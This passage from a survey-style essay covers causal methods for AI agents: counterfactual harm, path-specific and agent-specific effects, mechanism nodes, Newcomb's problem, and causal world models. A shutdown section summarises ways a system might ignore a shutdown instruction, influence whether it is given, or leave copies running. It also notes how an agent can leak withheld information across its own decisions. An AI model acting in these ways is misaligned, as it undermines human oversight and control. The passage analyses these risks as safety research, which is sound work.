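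Later work has extended the condition, but the obstacle remains. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) covers actions repeated over time and hidden common causes, where a group of variables can serve as the witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with the same four paths as the recommender with visits. Under the standard assumptions, researchers can identify the direct effect, the effect through visits alone and the combined effect of the two paths through taste. They need stronger assumptions to divide that combined effect between A → M → Y and A → M → V → Y.

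Some effects involving a recanting witness can still be identified. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes how researchers identify the effect that goes straight from an action to a later mediator when an earlier mediator influences both that mediator and the outcome. They again have to assume that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. Linear models avoid the problem entirely, as Avin and colleagues mention, because the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients.

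### Why several steps make it worse

A path-specific objective for a single step avoids the problem. It blocks only the arrow from the article to taste, and Avin and colleagues prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action.

Over several steps, the objective also has to leave out the arrow from a user's loyalty to their later taste, but it should still count the clicks that loyalty brings directly. This makes loyalty a recanting witness. The same is true of any other lasting part of the environment that the agent may legitimately influence, if it affects both the reward and the delicate variable. At least one such variable is very likely to exist in an environment where most things at one step influence most things at the next.

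Farquhar and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments cannot identify their objective beyond a single step. (They print the criterion with a stray negation that reverses its meaning, but their conclusion agrees with the original theorem.) They add that milder assumptions could sometimes bound the effect.

### Three populations with the same trial results

Counterfactual harm runs into the same difficulty with the outcome itself. Consider again the treatment that cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent, when half of untreated patients survive. The harm of 0.1 calculated earlier assumed that the patients it kills are no more and no less robust than anyone else. A trial that recorded deaths and survivals would fit any of these populations equally well:

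| | Those it kills would have died anyway | Those it kills are a random draw | Those it kills would all have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Survive only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Survive only without treatment | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The harm is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Repeating the trial with a million patients would not show which value is right. Post-mortems would not either, even if they traced every death to an allergic reaction, because they could not show whether the disease would have killed the same patients.

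The difference can change what an agent does. With a harm aversion of λ = 2, treatment scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the three populations, while withholding it scores 0.5, so the agent treats patients in the first two populations but not in the third.

The trial does put limits on the harm. Anyone harmed by the treatment dies with it, so the harmed are at most 20 percent of patients. They also survive without it, so they are at most 50 percent. The smaller figure is the upper bound. At the other end, enough treated patients survive to include everyone who would have survived untreated, so the harm could be zero. If p₁ is the survival rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, then

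max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Further assumptions or data can narrow this range:

- Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it. It makes the harm exactly zero. A trial can refute it by finding a group in which treatment lowers survival, but no trial can confirm it. For a treatment with a fatal side effect, it assumes away the very thing in dispute.
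- Independence of the two outcomes fixes the harm at 0.1, but a trial cannot test this either.
- A measured trait can narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose that a blood test splits the patients into equal halves. In one half, survival is 90 percent untreated and 80 percent treated, and in the other it is 10 percent untreated and 80 percent treated. The bounds are 0.1 to 0.2 in the first half and 0 to 0.1 in the second, so the overall harm is between 0.05 and 0.15.
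- Records of what people choose for themselves can help too, a method that Koch and colleagues attribute to Li and Pearl. As an extreme case, suppose that outside the trial half of patients choose the treatment and all survive, while those who decline it all die. This is compatible with the trial, and it implies that the treatment would harm nobody. The first group survives with it, and the second would die without it.

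The last method works because people's choices can reflect unrecorded facts about them. It also assumes that patients outside the trial are the same kind of people as those in it.

When a range of possible values remains, a cautious agent can judge each policy by its worst case. Koch and colleagues warn that this can be too conservative or fail to produce any recommendation, and that the difficulty often grows with the number of treatments.

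### Replaying the noise in a simulator

A simulator seems to solve this problem, because its designers can run it with the default action, store every random number, and rerun it with another action and the same numbers. Each simulated patient then has an outcome under each action, and each simulated user has a taste after each article. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulated environment also lets designers assume the independence that experiments cannot establish.

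The answers are exact, but they are about the program. Here are three ways to write a simulator for the treatment above:

1. Draw one random number u between 0 and 1. The patient survives without treatment if u is below 0.5, and with treatment if u is below 0.8.
2. Draw two random numbers, u and v. The patient survives without treatment if u is below 0.5, and with treatment if v is below 0.8.
3. Draw one random number u. The patient survives without treatment if u is below 0.5, and with treatment if u is above 0.2.

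All three versions reproduce the trial perfectly. In the first, nobody who survives untreated dies when treated, so the harm is 0. In the second, the harm is 0.1. In the third, patients with u below 0.2 survive only if untreated, so the harm is 0.2. A programmer might choose between these versions for convenience, without realising that the choice determines whether the treatment harms anyone.

Even the order of events in the code can matter. If an action makes the program draw one extra random number, later events may receive different noise, and the two runs then no longer show the same world under two actions.

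None of this matters for total effects, because a simulator needs only the right probabilities to estimate them. To estimate harm, or path-specific effects with a recanting witness, designers would be wise to write several simulators that fit the data equally well and check how much their results differ.

### Limiting harm from a decision aid

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) put assumptions of this kind to practical use in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They consider a person who classifies something, such as an image, and must choose from a shortlist of labels provided by a program. The list contains the label that a classifier ranks first and any others that score above a threshold. Depending on the threshold, the list can range from a single label to all of them.

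Such lists can raise people's average accuracy, but they can also cause harm. Someone who would have chosen the right label unaided may get it wrong with the list, most obviously when the right label isn't on it. Straitouri and colleagues define harm as the frequency of such cases and consider two assumptions:

- Counterfactual monotonicity concerns individuals. If a person would pick the right label from a longer list, the same person would also pick it from any shorter list that still includes it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person is right unaided and the list omits the right label, so records of people working alone are enough to measure it. Nobody can test this assumption, because it compares two answers by the same person in the same situation.
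- Interventional monotonicity concerns rates. People choose the right label at least as often from the shorter list. An experiment can test this, but it gives only bounds. The lower bound is the harm under the first assumption. The upper bound adds the cases in which the person is wrong unaided and the list includes the right label.

The second bound needs explaining, because people who would be wrong without the list cannot be harmed by it. The uncertain cases are those in which the list contains the right label, but someone who would have found it unaided misses it. There can be no more of these cases than there are errors made with lists that contain the right label, and by assumption people would make at least as many errors on the same tasks without the list.

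For each possible threshold, the method counts the harmful cases that threshold would have caused in a sample of past decisions and adds one as a safety margin. With 1,000 past decisions and a limit of 5 percent, for example, it accepts a threshold that would have caused at most 49 harmful cases. If the first assumption holds and new cases resemble the old ones, the expected harm stays within the limit. Under the weaker assumption, the method keeps the upper bound within the limit instead, which leaves fewer acceptable thresholds and sometimes none.

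Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on photographs with added noise and 16 possible labels. One dataset has 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another has 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using lists. Every threshold that shortened any lists caused some harm. The thresholds the method accepted usually kept harm within the limit, but it also rejected many safe ones. With a limit of 1 percent, the thresholds that made people most accurate caused more harm than that limit allowed.

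The main experiments measured harm with the formula that follows from counterfactual monotonicity. They therefore show that the statistical procedure works if that assumption is true, but not how often the lists caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided. Straitouri and colleagues report that the bounds are often far apart under the testable assumption. They also treat all errors as equally harmful, which would be hard to accept in medical diagnosis.

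### Should such quantities guide decisions?

Some statisticians think that decisions should not depend on counterfactual harm at all. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) object to proposals by Pearl and others for choosing treatments for individual patients. They oppose giving weight to an outcome that nobody can observe, and call the approach "dangerously misguided". They would keep to standard decision theory, which compares the expected results of each treatment. Dawid, whose earlier proposal underlies structural causal influence models, goes further in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) and calls Pearl's analysis "utterly meaningless".

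Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud raise a more practical objection in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). When the outcome is death, a policy chosen by weighing counterfactual harm generally lets more people die than one chosen by comparing survival rates. In the third population, for example, the agent with λ = 2 withholds treatment, and 50 percent of people survive instead of 80. The agent also cannot know which population it is facing. If it penalises the upper bound on harm, as Richens and colleagues suggest when the true value is unknown, it withholds treatment in all three populations, including the one where treatment harms nobody.

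Scott Mueller and Pearl defend counterfactual reasoning. In a commentary quoted in Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they "strongly object" to the idea that a rational decision-maker could rely on experimental comparisons alone. Their position is appealing because a doctor who knew everything would treat only the patients whom the treatment would save, and survival rates do not measure how close a policy comes to that. Data that looks irrelevant beside a randomised trial, such as the records of patients' own choices, can also settle whether a treatment harms anyone.

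Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the objection misreads them. They claim a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, so people on both sides would make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". That qualification seems important, because an agent that weighs harm more heavily than benefit can disagree with one that compares survival rates.

In an August 2026 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues look for counterfactual preferences that data can support. They build on Koch and Imai's 2025 proof that a trial identifies the expected value of a utility function in every population only if the function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of just one action. With survival as 1 and death as 0, harm is Y(a₀) × (1 − Y(a₁)), which is not additive because it multiplies two outcomes. Benefit minus harm is additive because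 it equals Y(a₁) − Y(a₀). A penalty for treating anyone who would have survived untreated, whether or not the treatment hurts them, is also additive, because its size depends only on the untreated survival rate.

With two options, however, an additive utility always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. The penalty just mentioned, for example, is equivalent to placing extra value on surviving without treatment. Additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility reproduces only when there are three or more options. Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal to compare chances of survival instead of outcomes also avoids the identification problem, but Koch and colleagues prove that under mild conditions it too gives the same recommendations as an ordinary utility. So for the choice of whether to treat, Dawid and Senn seem to be right about how much a trial alone can support.

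The two sides disagree less when somebody finds a trait that predicts who will be harmed. In the blood-test example, anyone comparing survival rates would treat only the second half of patients, because the first half survive more often without treatment. Survival would rise from 80 to 85 percent. A harm-averse agent with λ = 2 would do the same, even if it assumed that treatment does as much harm as possible in the second half. Treatment scores at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 there, and no treatment scores 0.1.

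## Later decisions, other agents and policies that respond

A recommender chooses articles every day, and its users, its competitors and its own later choices all respond to what it did before. This makes the results of its choices harder to compare than those of a doctor who chooses once between two treatments. Causal graphs can represent the responses, but the number of paths grows very quickly. The graphs also need an extra kind of node to show whether another agent has changed how it responds.

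### Giving each variable a time

A user's taste affects their loyalty to a site, because people return to sites that offer what they like. Loyalty also affects taste, because people who return more often see more of the site's articles. Drawing arrows in both directions between the two variables would form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. The usual solution is to use a separate copy of each variable for each time step. Taste this week then influences loyalty next week, and loyalty this week influences taste next week. No arrow runs backwards in time, so the graph has no loop.

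This makes the graph much larger. Suppose an article affects both taste and loyalty at step 1, each of these affects both at the next step, and the reward at step 10 depends on both. Every path from the article to the reward passes through either taste or loyalty at each of the ten steps. There are therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, only one of which never passes through loyalty.

That count leaves out the recommender's later choices. If the recommender also picks a new article at each of steps 1 to 9 after observing taste and loyalty, a path can continue from each of these steps to the next either directly or through the new article, so there are 2 × 4⁹ = 524,288 paths.

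Even among many paths, a single one can account for a sizeable share of the total effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the article raises taste and loyalty by 1 each in a linear model. At each of the nine later steps, each variable keeps 0.8 of its own value and gains 0.1 of the other's, and the reward is their sum. The total effect on the reward is 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.77. The single path that stays in taste contributes 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, which is 17 percent of the total. Finding the total in a linear model does not require listing the paths. In models where paths interact, 1,024 separate effects would be hard to interpret even if someone computed them.

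The modeller also has to choose the length of a step. With weekly steps, a single arrow represents the influence of this week's taste on next week's loyalty. With daily steps, that influence is no longer direct, because it passes through taste and loyalty on the days between. "Taste" is also now ten variables, so a designer who wants to exclude effects that pass through taste has to specify at which times.

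In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of paths can grow exponentially and that many of them have no clear practical meaning. They propose asking instead how much of an effect passes through agents' later choices and how much through the environment.

### Other agents as mediators

If another agent's choice lies on a path from an action to an outcome, it is a mediator like any other. In Pearl's example of a firm that hides a decision from a competitor, the effect without the competitor's reaction is a natural direct effect. Suppose the decision is a price cut and the firm's profits, in invented units, are as follows:

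| | Competitor keeps its price | Competitor cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its price | 10 | 6 |
| Firm cuts its price | 14 | 9 |

The competitor cuts its price if and only if it sees the firm do so. The total effect of the cut is 9 − 10 = −1. If the firm can hide the cut, for example by offering private discounts, the effect is 14 − 10 = 4. If the firm only pretends to cut its price and the competitor believes it, the effect is 6 − 10 = −4. The firm should therefore cut its price only if it can keep the cut secret.

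These calculations assume that the competitor follows the same rule throughout, which is reasonable for one secret discount. If the firm hid its discounts routinely, the competitor might find out and stop relying on published prices, and the 14 in the table would no longer be available.

### Effects that pass through chosen agents

When agents act repeatedly, each responds to the other's responses, which makes it harder to isolate the part of an effect that passes through one of them. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues study this in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), using a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it.

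Suppose the system recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but would probably have survived if the system had recommended treatment E. Perhaps E is the better treatment. Or perhaps the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something else that worked, in which case recommending C looks less like a mistake. The total effect of recommending C instead of E is the same in both cases.

With a single round, a path-specific effect can separate them: the clinician responds as if the system had recommended E, while everything else responds to C. With several rounds, one could also hold the system's later recommendations at what they actually were, but neither obvious choice of paths then gives sensible results:

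- If we block the arrow from the system's first recommendation to the patient's condition, the effect is zero for a clinician who ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is critical. But E could have changed the patient's condition, and so changed when the clinician took over.
- If we leave that arrow open, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

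Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore define an agent-specific effect, which measures how an action affects an outcome through a chosen set of agents. To find the effect that passes through the clinician, they combine three scenarios with the same noise terms:

1. In the alternative scenario, the system recommends E and everything else follows. Record what the clinician does.
2. In the actual scenario, the system recommended C. Record what the system did afterwards.
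3. In the combined scenario, the system starts with C and then repeats its actual recommendations, while the clinician takes the actions recorded in the alternative scenario. The patient's condition follows from these choices.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome of the combined scenario minus the actual outcome. If the clinician never overrides the system, the combined scenario is the same as the actual one, so the effect is zero, as it should be. Ordinary path-specific effects cannot express this quantity because they draw on only two scenarios.

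The definition is difficult to apply to real data. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the recanting witness condition to prove that neither observations nor experiments can identify the effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. To identify it, they assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have an order and a higher value of the noise never moves the variable down that order.

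This assumption determines the answers to questions that data cannot settle. Three simulators reproduced the same medical trial, but noise monotonicity holds only for the one in which the treatment harmed nobody. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that every process of the kind they study has a version that satisfies the assumption, so no record of behaviour could contradict it. It is therefore convenient for calculation but a weak basis for deciding who was responsible for a patient's death.

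Their sepsis experiment used 100 failed treatments for each level of the clinician's trust in the system. They found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have given the patient at least an 80 percent chance of success. Many of these effects depended on how the clinician would have responded. Even at a fairly high level of trust (0.6 on a scale where 1 means the clinician never overrides the system), close to 40 percent of the alternative recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75.

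The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust increased, and it reached zero when the clinician always accepted the system's recommendations. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point. This supports the new definition as a description of influence between agents, but it does not test the assumption about noise, because the simulator supplied only probabilities and the true counterfactuals were unknown.

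A second experiment could test it, because the researchers had written the full causal model. Six agents moved through a small network and tried to spread out evenly by the end. Small errors in the agents' policies had little effect on the estimates, but assuming the wrong order for the variables' values could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar results, but this doesn't show that the same would hold in other settings.

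### Splitting an effect between agents and the environment

The 2024 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues divides the total effect of a different action. Let a₀ be the actual action and a₁ the alternative, and let C(a) be all the choices that agents would make after action a. Y(a₀, C(a₁)) is then the outcome if the environment responds to the actual action but the agents make the choices that would have followed the alternative. The averages below are over the noise terms that are consistent with what happened:

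E[Y(a₁)] − Y(a₀) = (E[Y(a₀, C(a₁))] − Y(a₀)) − (E[Y(a₀, C(a₁))] − E[Y(a₁)])

The first bracket is the effect through later choices. The second is the change that would result if, after the alternative action, the agents kept their new choices but the environment behaved as if the original action had been taken. The equation has the same form as Pearl's identity for direct and indirect effects, with the agents' later choices as the mediator.

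At step 10 of one failed treatment, the clinician accepted a recommendation to give antibiotics and mechanical ventilation. Replacing the ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have given the treatment a 0.82 probability of success. Later choices by the clinician and the system account for 0.374 of this total effect, and changes in the patient's condition account for 0.446.

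Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.374 between the two agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. They calculate how much each agent's responses add when the other agent does not respond and when it does, then average the two amounts. This gives about 0.22 for the AI system and 0.16 for the clinician.

They suggest that such figures could help to assign blame. If the clinician could have foreseen how the treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the system would respond, the clinician would receive 73.5 percent of the blame, which is everything except the system's share. That figure seems too precise. The shares depend on the assumption about noise, and averaging over the order in which agents respond is a convention for dividing an interaction fairly. It does not measure how much of the interaction each agent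 caused.

The division can also be misleading when some agents give orders and others carry them out. In another experiment, a language model planned a delivery task for two agents that moved through a grid. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of the pink one the planner had told it to pick up. The planner then told that agent to deliver the object to the green location. The method assigned all of the effect that passed through later choices to the agent carrying the object and none to the planner, because the planner's instructions affect the environment only through other agents. In an accident investigation, assigning no share to the agent that gave the instructions could be seriously wrong.

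The researchers also divided the effect through the environment among the steps that followed. A step's share depends on how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about this part of the effect. In the failed treatment, the method assigned nearly all of this part to the patient's condition at step 13. The shares show where an investigator most needs information, not where the effect passed. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, the method cannot divide the effect among steps.

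In a larger test with 8,728 alternative actions, the separate effects through the clinician and the system did not add up to their joint effect, with a discrepancy of up to 95 percent. The Shapley shares add up by definition.

### Does the other agent know about the change?

All of these calculations keep each agent's policy fixed. The clinician may choose a different treatment when the patient's condition changes, but still follows the same rule. Sometimes the other agent would change the rule itself, depending on what it knows.

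Hammond and colleagues describe a job market in which a worker is either hard-working or lazy. A firm's automated hiring system can observe whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and getting a degree subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

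At these costs, lazy people would also study if a degree guaranteed a job. Suppose instead that a degree costs lazy people 6, and that 25 percent of applicants are hard-working. One stable arrangement is then that only hard workers study and the firm hires only graduates. Now suppose somebody gives every applicant a degree. The firm hires them all if it doesn't know about this. If it does know, it can no longer use degrees to tell applicants apart, and it hires nobody, because hiring is worthwhile only if more than a third of the applicants are hard-working.

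| | Applicants hired | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only hard workers have degrees | 25% | 0.75 |
| Everyone has a degree and the firm doesn't know | 100% | −0.75 |
| Everyone has a degree and the firm knows | 0% | −0.25 |

The same change in degrees raises hiring by 75 percentage points if the firm's hiring policy stays fixed, but lowers it by 25 if the firm sets its policy knowing about the change. The ordinary intervention do(degree = yes) gives the 75-point increase, because it replaces the function for degrees and leaves the hiring policy alone. That is right for forged certificates that the firm has not noticed, but wrong for a law that the government announces before the firm sets its policy. The arrows from the worker's type to the degree, and from the degree to the hiring decision, are the same in both cases.

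### Mechanism nodes

To represent the difference, Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism node for every variable in the graph. A decision's mechanism node stands for the policy behind it, and any other variable's mechanism node stands for the probabilities that link the variable to its parents. An arrow runs from each mechanism node to its variable, and arrows between mechanism nodes show which policies would change in response to other policies or to the environment. They call the result a causal game when it involves several agents and the ordinary arrows are causal.

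In the job market, an arrow runs from the workers' policy node to the firm's policy node. Forged certificates change only the degree, so the firm's policy stays the same. The announced law changes the workers' policy for obtaining degrees, which affects the firm's policy through the arrow between these two mechanism nodes.

These arrows can form loops, unlike those between ordinary variables. The firm's best policy depends on which workers study, and the workers' best policy depends on whom the firm hires. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. There may be more than one equilibrium. In the modified job market, another equilibrium is that nobody studies and the firm's policy is to reject everyone, including graduates. The firm loses nothing by this policy of rejecting graduates, because there are none.

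A question about cause and effect can therefore have several answers. An announced law that gave everyone a degree would reduce hiring from 25 percent to zero in the first equilibrium, but hiring is already zero in the second. Hammond and colleagues ask whether a claim is true in every equilibrium. The claim that the law would reduce hiring is not, because hiring would not fall in the second. The modeller also has to assume how agents choose their policies, and people or AI systems that do not respond optimally may behave differently from any equilibrium.

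In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used mechanism nodes to identify agents. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If users' clicks stopped depending on their tastes, a retrained recommender would choose different articles, but a program that showed articles in alphabetical order would not, so only the recommender counts as an agent. Under this definition, experimenters can test whether a system is an agent, and the modeller does not have to assume it when drawing a decision node.

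### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

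In Newcomb's problem, the act comes after the prediction, so no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Both have arrows to the payoff. Intervening on the act does not change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever it contains.

But the predictor had some basis for its prediction. Suppose it examined the person's policy and is right 99 percent of the time. The graph then needs a mechanism node for the policy, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. If we intervene on the policy instead, we get these results:

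| Policy | Chance of $1 million | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |

If the action is the choice of policy and the default is to take only the closed box, switching to both boxes gains $1,000 through the act and loses $980,000 through the prediction, for a total loss of $979,000. As in the job market, the effect of intervening on a single act has the opposite sign from the effect of intervening on a policy that others can learn about.

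This does not settle what the person should do. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes can treat yesterday's policy and today's as separate nodes. The predictor examined yesterday's policy, so changing the policy today will not alter the prediction. Today's policy has an arrow only to the act, so the person should take both boxes, even if they would have done better to commit to one box last week. Philosophers who favour taking one box can reply that the person is deciding what kind of decision-maker to be, and that the predictor has already responded to that. The two sides disagree about which node in the graph a person controls while deliberating.

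The question is easier for a designer who writes or trains the agent before the predictor examines it, because the designer sets the policy that the predictor sees and can compare the two rows of the table.

The problem also affects the graphical test of an agent's incentives. The ordinary graph has no path from the action to the prediction, which suggests that the agent has no reason to influence the prediction. But if training rewards whole policies by their results, and other agents respond to those policies, training will select for policies that lead to favourable predictions. A missing path from the action is therefore reassuring only if nothing else in the environment responds to the policy.

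### Arrows that depend on the situation

Pushing a door opens it if it is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked. As with the gas grill and its igniter, an ordinary causal graph can include the lock as a second cause of the door's opening, but it does not show that pushing has no effect when the door is locked.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents such cases with a meta-causal graph, which consists of several causal graphs over the same variables and a rule that selects one of them according to the state of the environment. For the door, only one of the two graphs has an arrow from pushing to opening. An agent must learn both the graphs and the selection rule, because nobody labels the situations in advance.

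Zhao and colleagues' method groups similar states and estimates a graph for each group. The agent earns a reward for visiting states where it is unsure which arrows are present, and it tests arrows by changing one variable and observing the others. Zhao and colleagues prove that experiments can identify each graph if, for every arrow, some experiment changes exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects. To identify the groups, they assume that a graph learned from data that mixes several situations would contain every arrow present in any of those situations.

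The test results are promising but modest. One set of tests compared how accurately several methods predicted unfamiliar states in a simulated environment. In the setting where the new method had its largest advantage, it scored 63 percent (with a reported spread of 14 points) and the best existing method scored 58 percent (with a spread of 10). In the other five settings, the two differed by about 1 to 2.5 points. Removing the experimental checks reduced the new method's accuracy from 63 to 48 percent in the first setting but slightly increased it in one of the others.

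The definition is also limited because the rule selects a graph from the state that the agent observes, so two situations that look identical must have the same graph. If a locked door looks exactly like an unlocked one, no such rule exists. The same problem can arise with other agents. A firm that has heard about forged certificates may look just like one that has not, although the two will treat graduates differently.

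When the arrows in a causal graph change over time, a path may carry an effect at one step and none at the next. An agent's own action can cause the change, for example by unlocking a door. A designer who approved the agent while the door was locked would have examined a graph without the path that unlocking it creates.

### Agents that can change themselves

Mechanism nodes separate an agent's policy from the events it governs. An arrow runs from the policy to the action, but not from the action back to the policy. This suits an agent whose designers fix its policy before it acts. If an agent can edit its own code, or its developers train it further on the results of what it does, its actions influence its later policy.

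A modeller can give policies a time index too. The policy at step 2 then becomes an ordinary variable, with the action at step 1 among its causes. But some other rule must determine how the policy changes, and that rule needs its own mechanism node. If the agent can also influence this rule, the same problem arises. At some point the modeller has to assume that the agent cannot influence a particular rule, and the reliability of the analysis depends on that assumption.

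Shutting down an agent raises similar difficulties. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, discusses three ways a shutdown button might fail to protect the person in charge: the system might ignore the instruction, influence whether the person gives it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. In the second case, the person is a mediator between the system's earlier action and its later one. In the third, a single decision node no longer covers everything the system can do.

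Carey shows that the system will not harm the person if it is obedient and cautious and the person is vigilant. Vigilance is hard to guarantee because the person may depend on the system for information. Carey concludes that researchers still need a theory of how to design incentives for a system to provide everything the person needs to know.

### Limits of incentive analysis in practice

The thesis also found that an agent with several decisions can defeat attempts to keep information from it. Suppose one part of a recommender sees a user's location and chooses the page layout, and another part sees only the layout and chooses the article. The designers have removed the arrow from location to the article decision, but the first part can choose layouts that reveal the location to the second. Carey looked for a complete graphical test of whether an observation can be valuable to a decision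 when agents do not remember everything they have seen and done. Carey found a test for some graphs, but in others the agent could pass on the missing information through its other decisions, and a complete test remains an open problem.

Carey also lists more practical limits. By 2024 only a handful of researchers had used these ideas about incentives in experiments, partly because the ideas require causal knowledge that designers often lack. A path-specific objective for a recommender, for example, requires some model of how users' tastes change. Most advanced systems did not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. Even if a system has learned how its actions affect people, that knowledge may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it. A redesigned system may also perform worse than the original, which gives companies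 a reason not to adopt it.

Measuring the strength of an incentive is also difficult. The graphical tests cannot do it, and it requires counterfactual comparisons that experiments often cannot support. Carey suggests either assuming that certain variables are independent or finding new definitions of incentives that are easier to test. The thesis also recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using causal graphs where they help, rather than developing concepts first and then looking for applications. The shutdown analysis, which had to consider exactly how a system responds to an instruction, is an example.

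## Whether a capable agent must know what its own actions change

An AI assistant that gives a burglar the code to somebody's alarm causes harm only through what the burglar does next. Designers can forbid the assistant from sharing alarm codes, but they cannot list in advance every action that causes harm indirectly. To recognise the others, the assistant has to predict the steps between its action and the harm. If it cannot predict them, a penalty on indirect harm will not change what it does.

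Carey's thesis lists a lack of causal knowledge as one of the main obstacles to using causal methods in practice. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that sufficiently capable agents must already have this knowledge. It also argues that designers could extract the knowledge and use it to apply formal definitions of harm, intention and incentives. The argument is based on a theorem about agents that perform well when their environment changes.

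### A theorem about agents that adapt

The theorem covers an agent with one decision and one utility. After somebody changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, the agent has to choose well without further training. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them and has to work out from existing knowledge how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

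The theorem uses four terms:

- A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. It can fix the variable, as do(X = x) does, but it can also move an object two metres to the left or swap "yes" and "no". A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities.
- Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one.
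- A policy oracle is anything that returns an optimal policy for each change in a given set. An agent that adapts perfectly is a policy oracle.
- Domain dependence means that the best policy is not the same in every version of the environment. Without this condition, an agent could adapt perfectly by never changing its behaviour.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments that meet their conditions, an experimenter can reconstruct the causal graph and the probability of each variable given its parents. The proof assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function and can consult a policy oracle, which gives the agent's policy under any mixture of local interventions. The reconstruction covers every variable that influences utility, including those the agent never observes.

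The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned exceptions. For example, X might affect how widely Y varies but not its average, while utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X then never changes expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices whether or not there is an arrow from X to Y.

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. To control its utility despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the utility node's parents influence utility. To cope with disturbances further upstream, it has to know how those parents depend on their own parents, and so on.

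Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem covers agents with some regret. If an agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the experimenter can recover an approximate model whose errors are roughly proportional to δ, although it may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Ordinary training data may therefore not be enough to make a system adaptable. A system that predicts a disease from a symptom can learn exactly how often the two occur together. But that frequency does not determine which one causes the other, and the system needs that information to adapt to every change in either one. Its designers would need further assumptions or data from changed environments.

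### Unmediated tasks

Richens and Everitt prove their theorems only for unmediated decision tasks, in which the action affects utility but does not affect any environment variable that utility depends on. In weather forecasting, a typical case, the forecaster's score depends on the forecast and the weather, and the forecast does not change the weather. In a mediated decision task, the agent's action affects its utility through the environment and may also affect it directly.

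An example from Oregon State University shows how much the restriction leaves out. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describe an AI agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its utility is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it uses the sprinkler. The causal paths to utility are:

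month → rain → wet grass → utility

sprinkler → wet grass → utility

sprinkler → utility

To make this task unmediated, we would have to delete the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass, so the agent could spend water but not wet anything. In the recommender graph, we would have to delete the arrow from article to taste. A car that affects traffic and a robot that moves the objects it works with also have mediated tasks. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that the restriction limits the results to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

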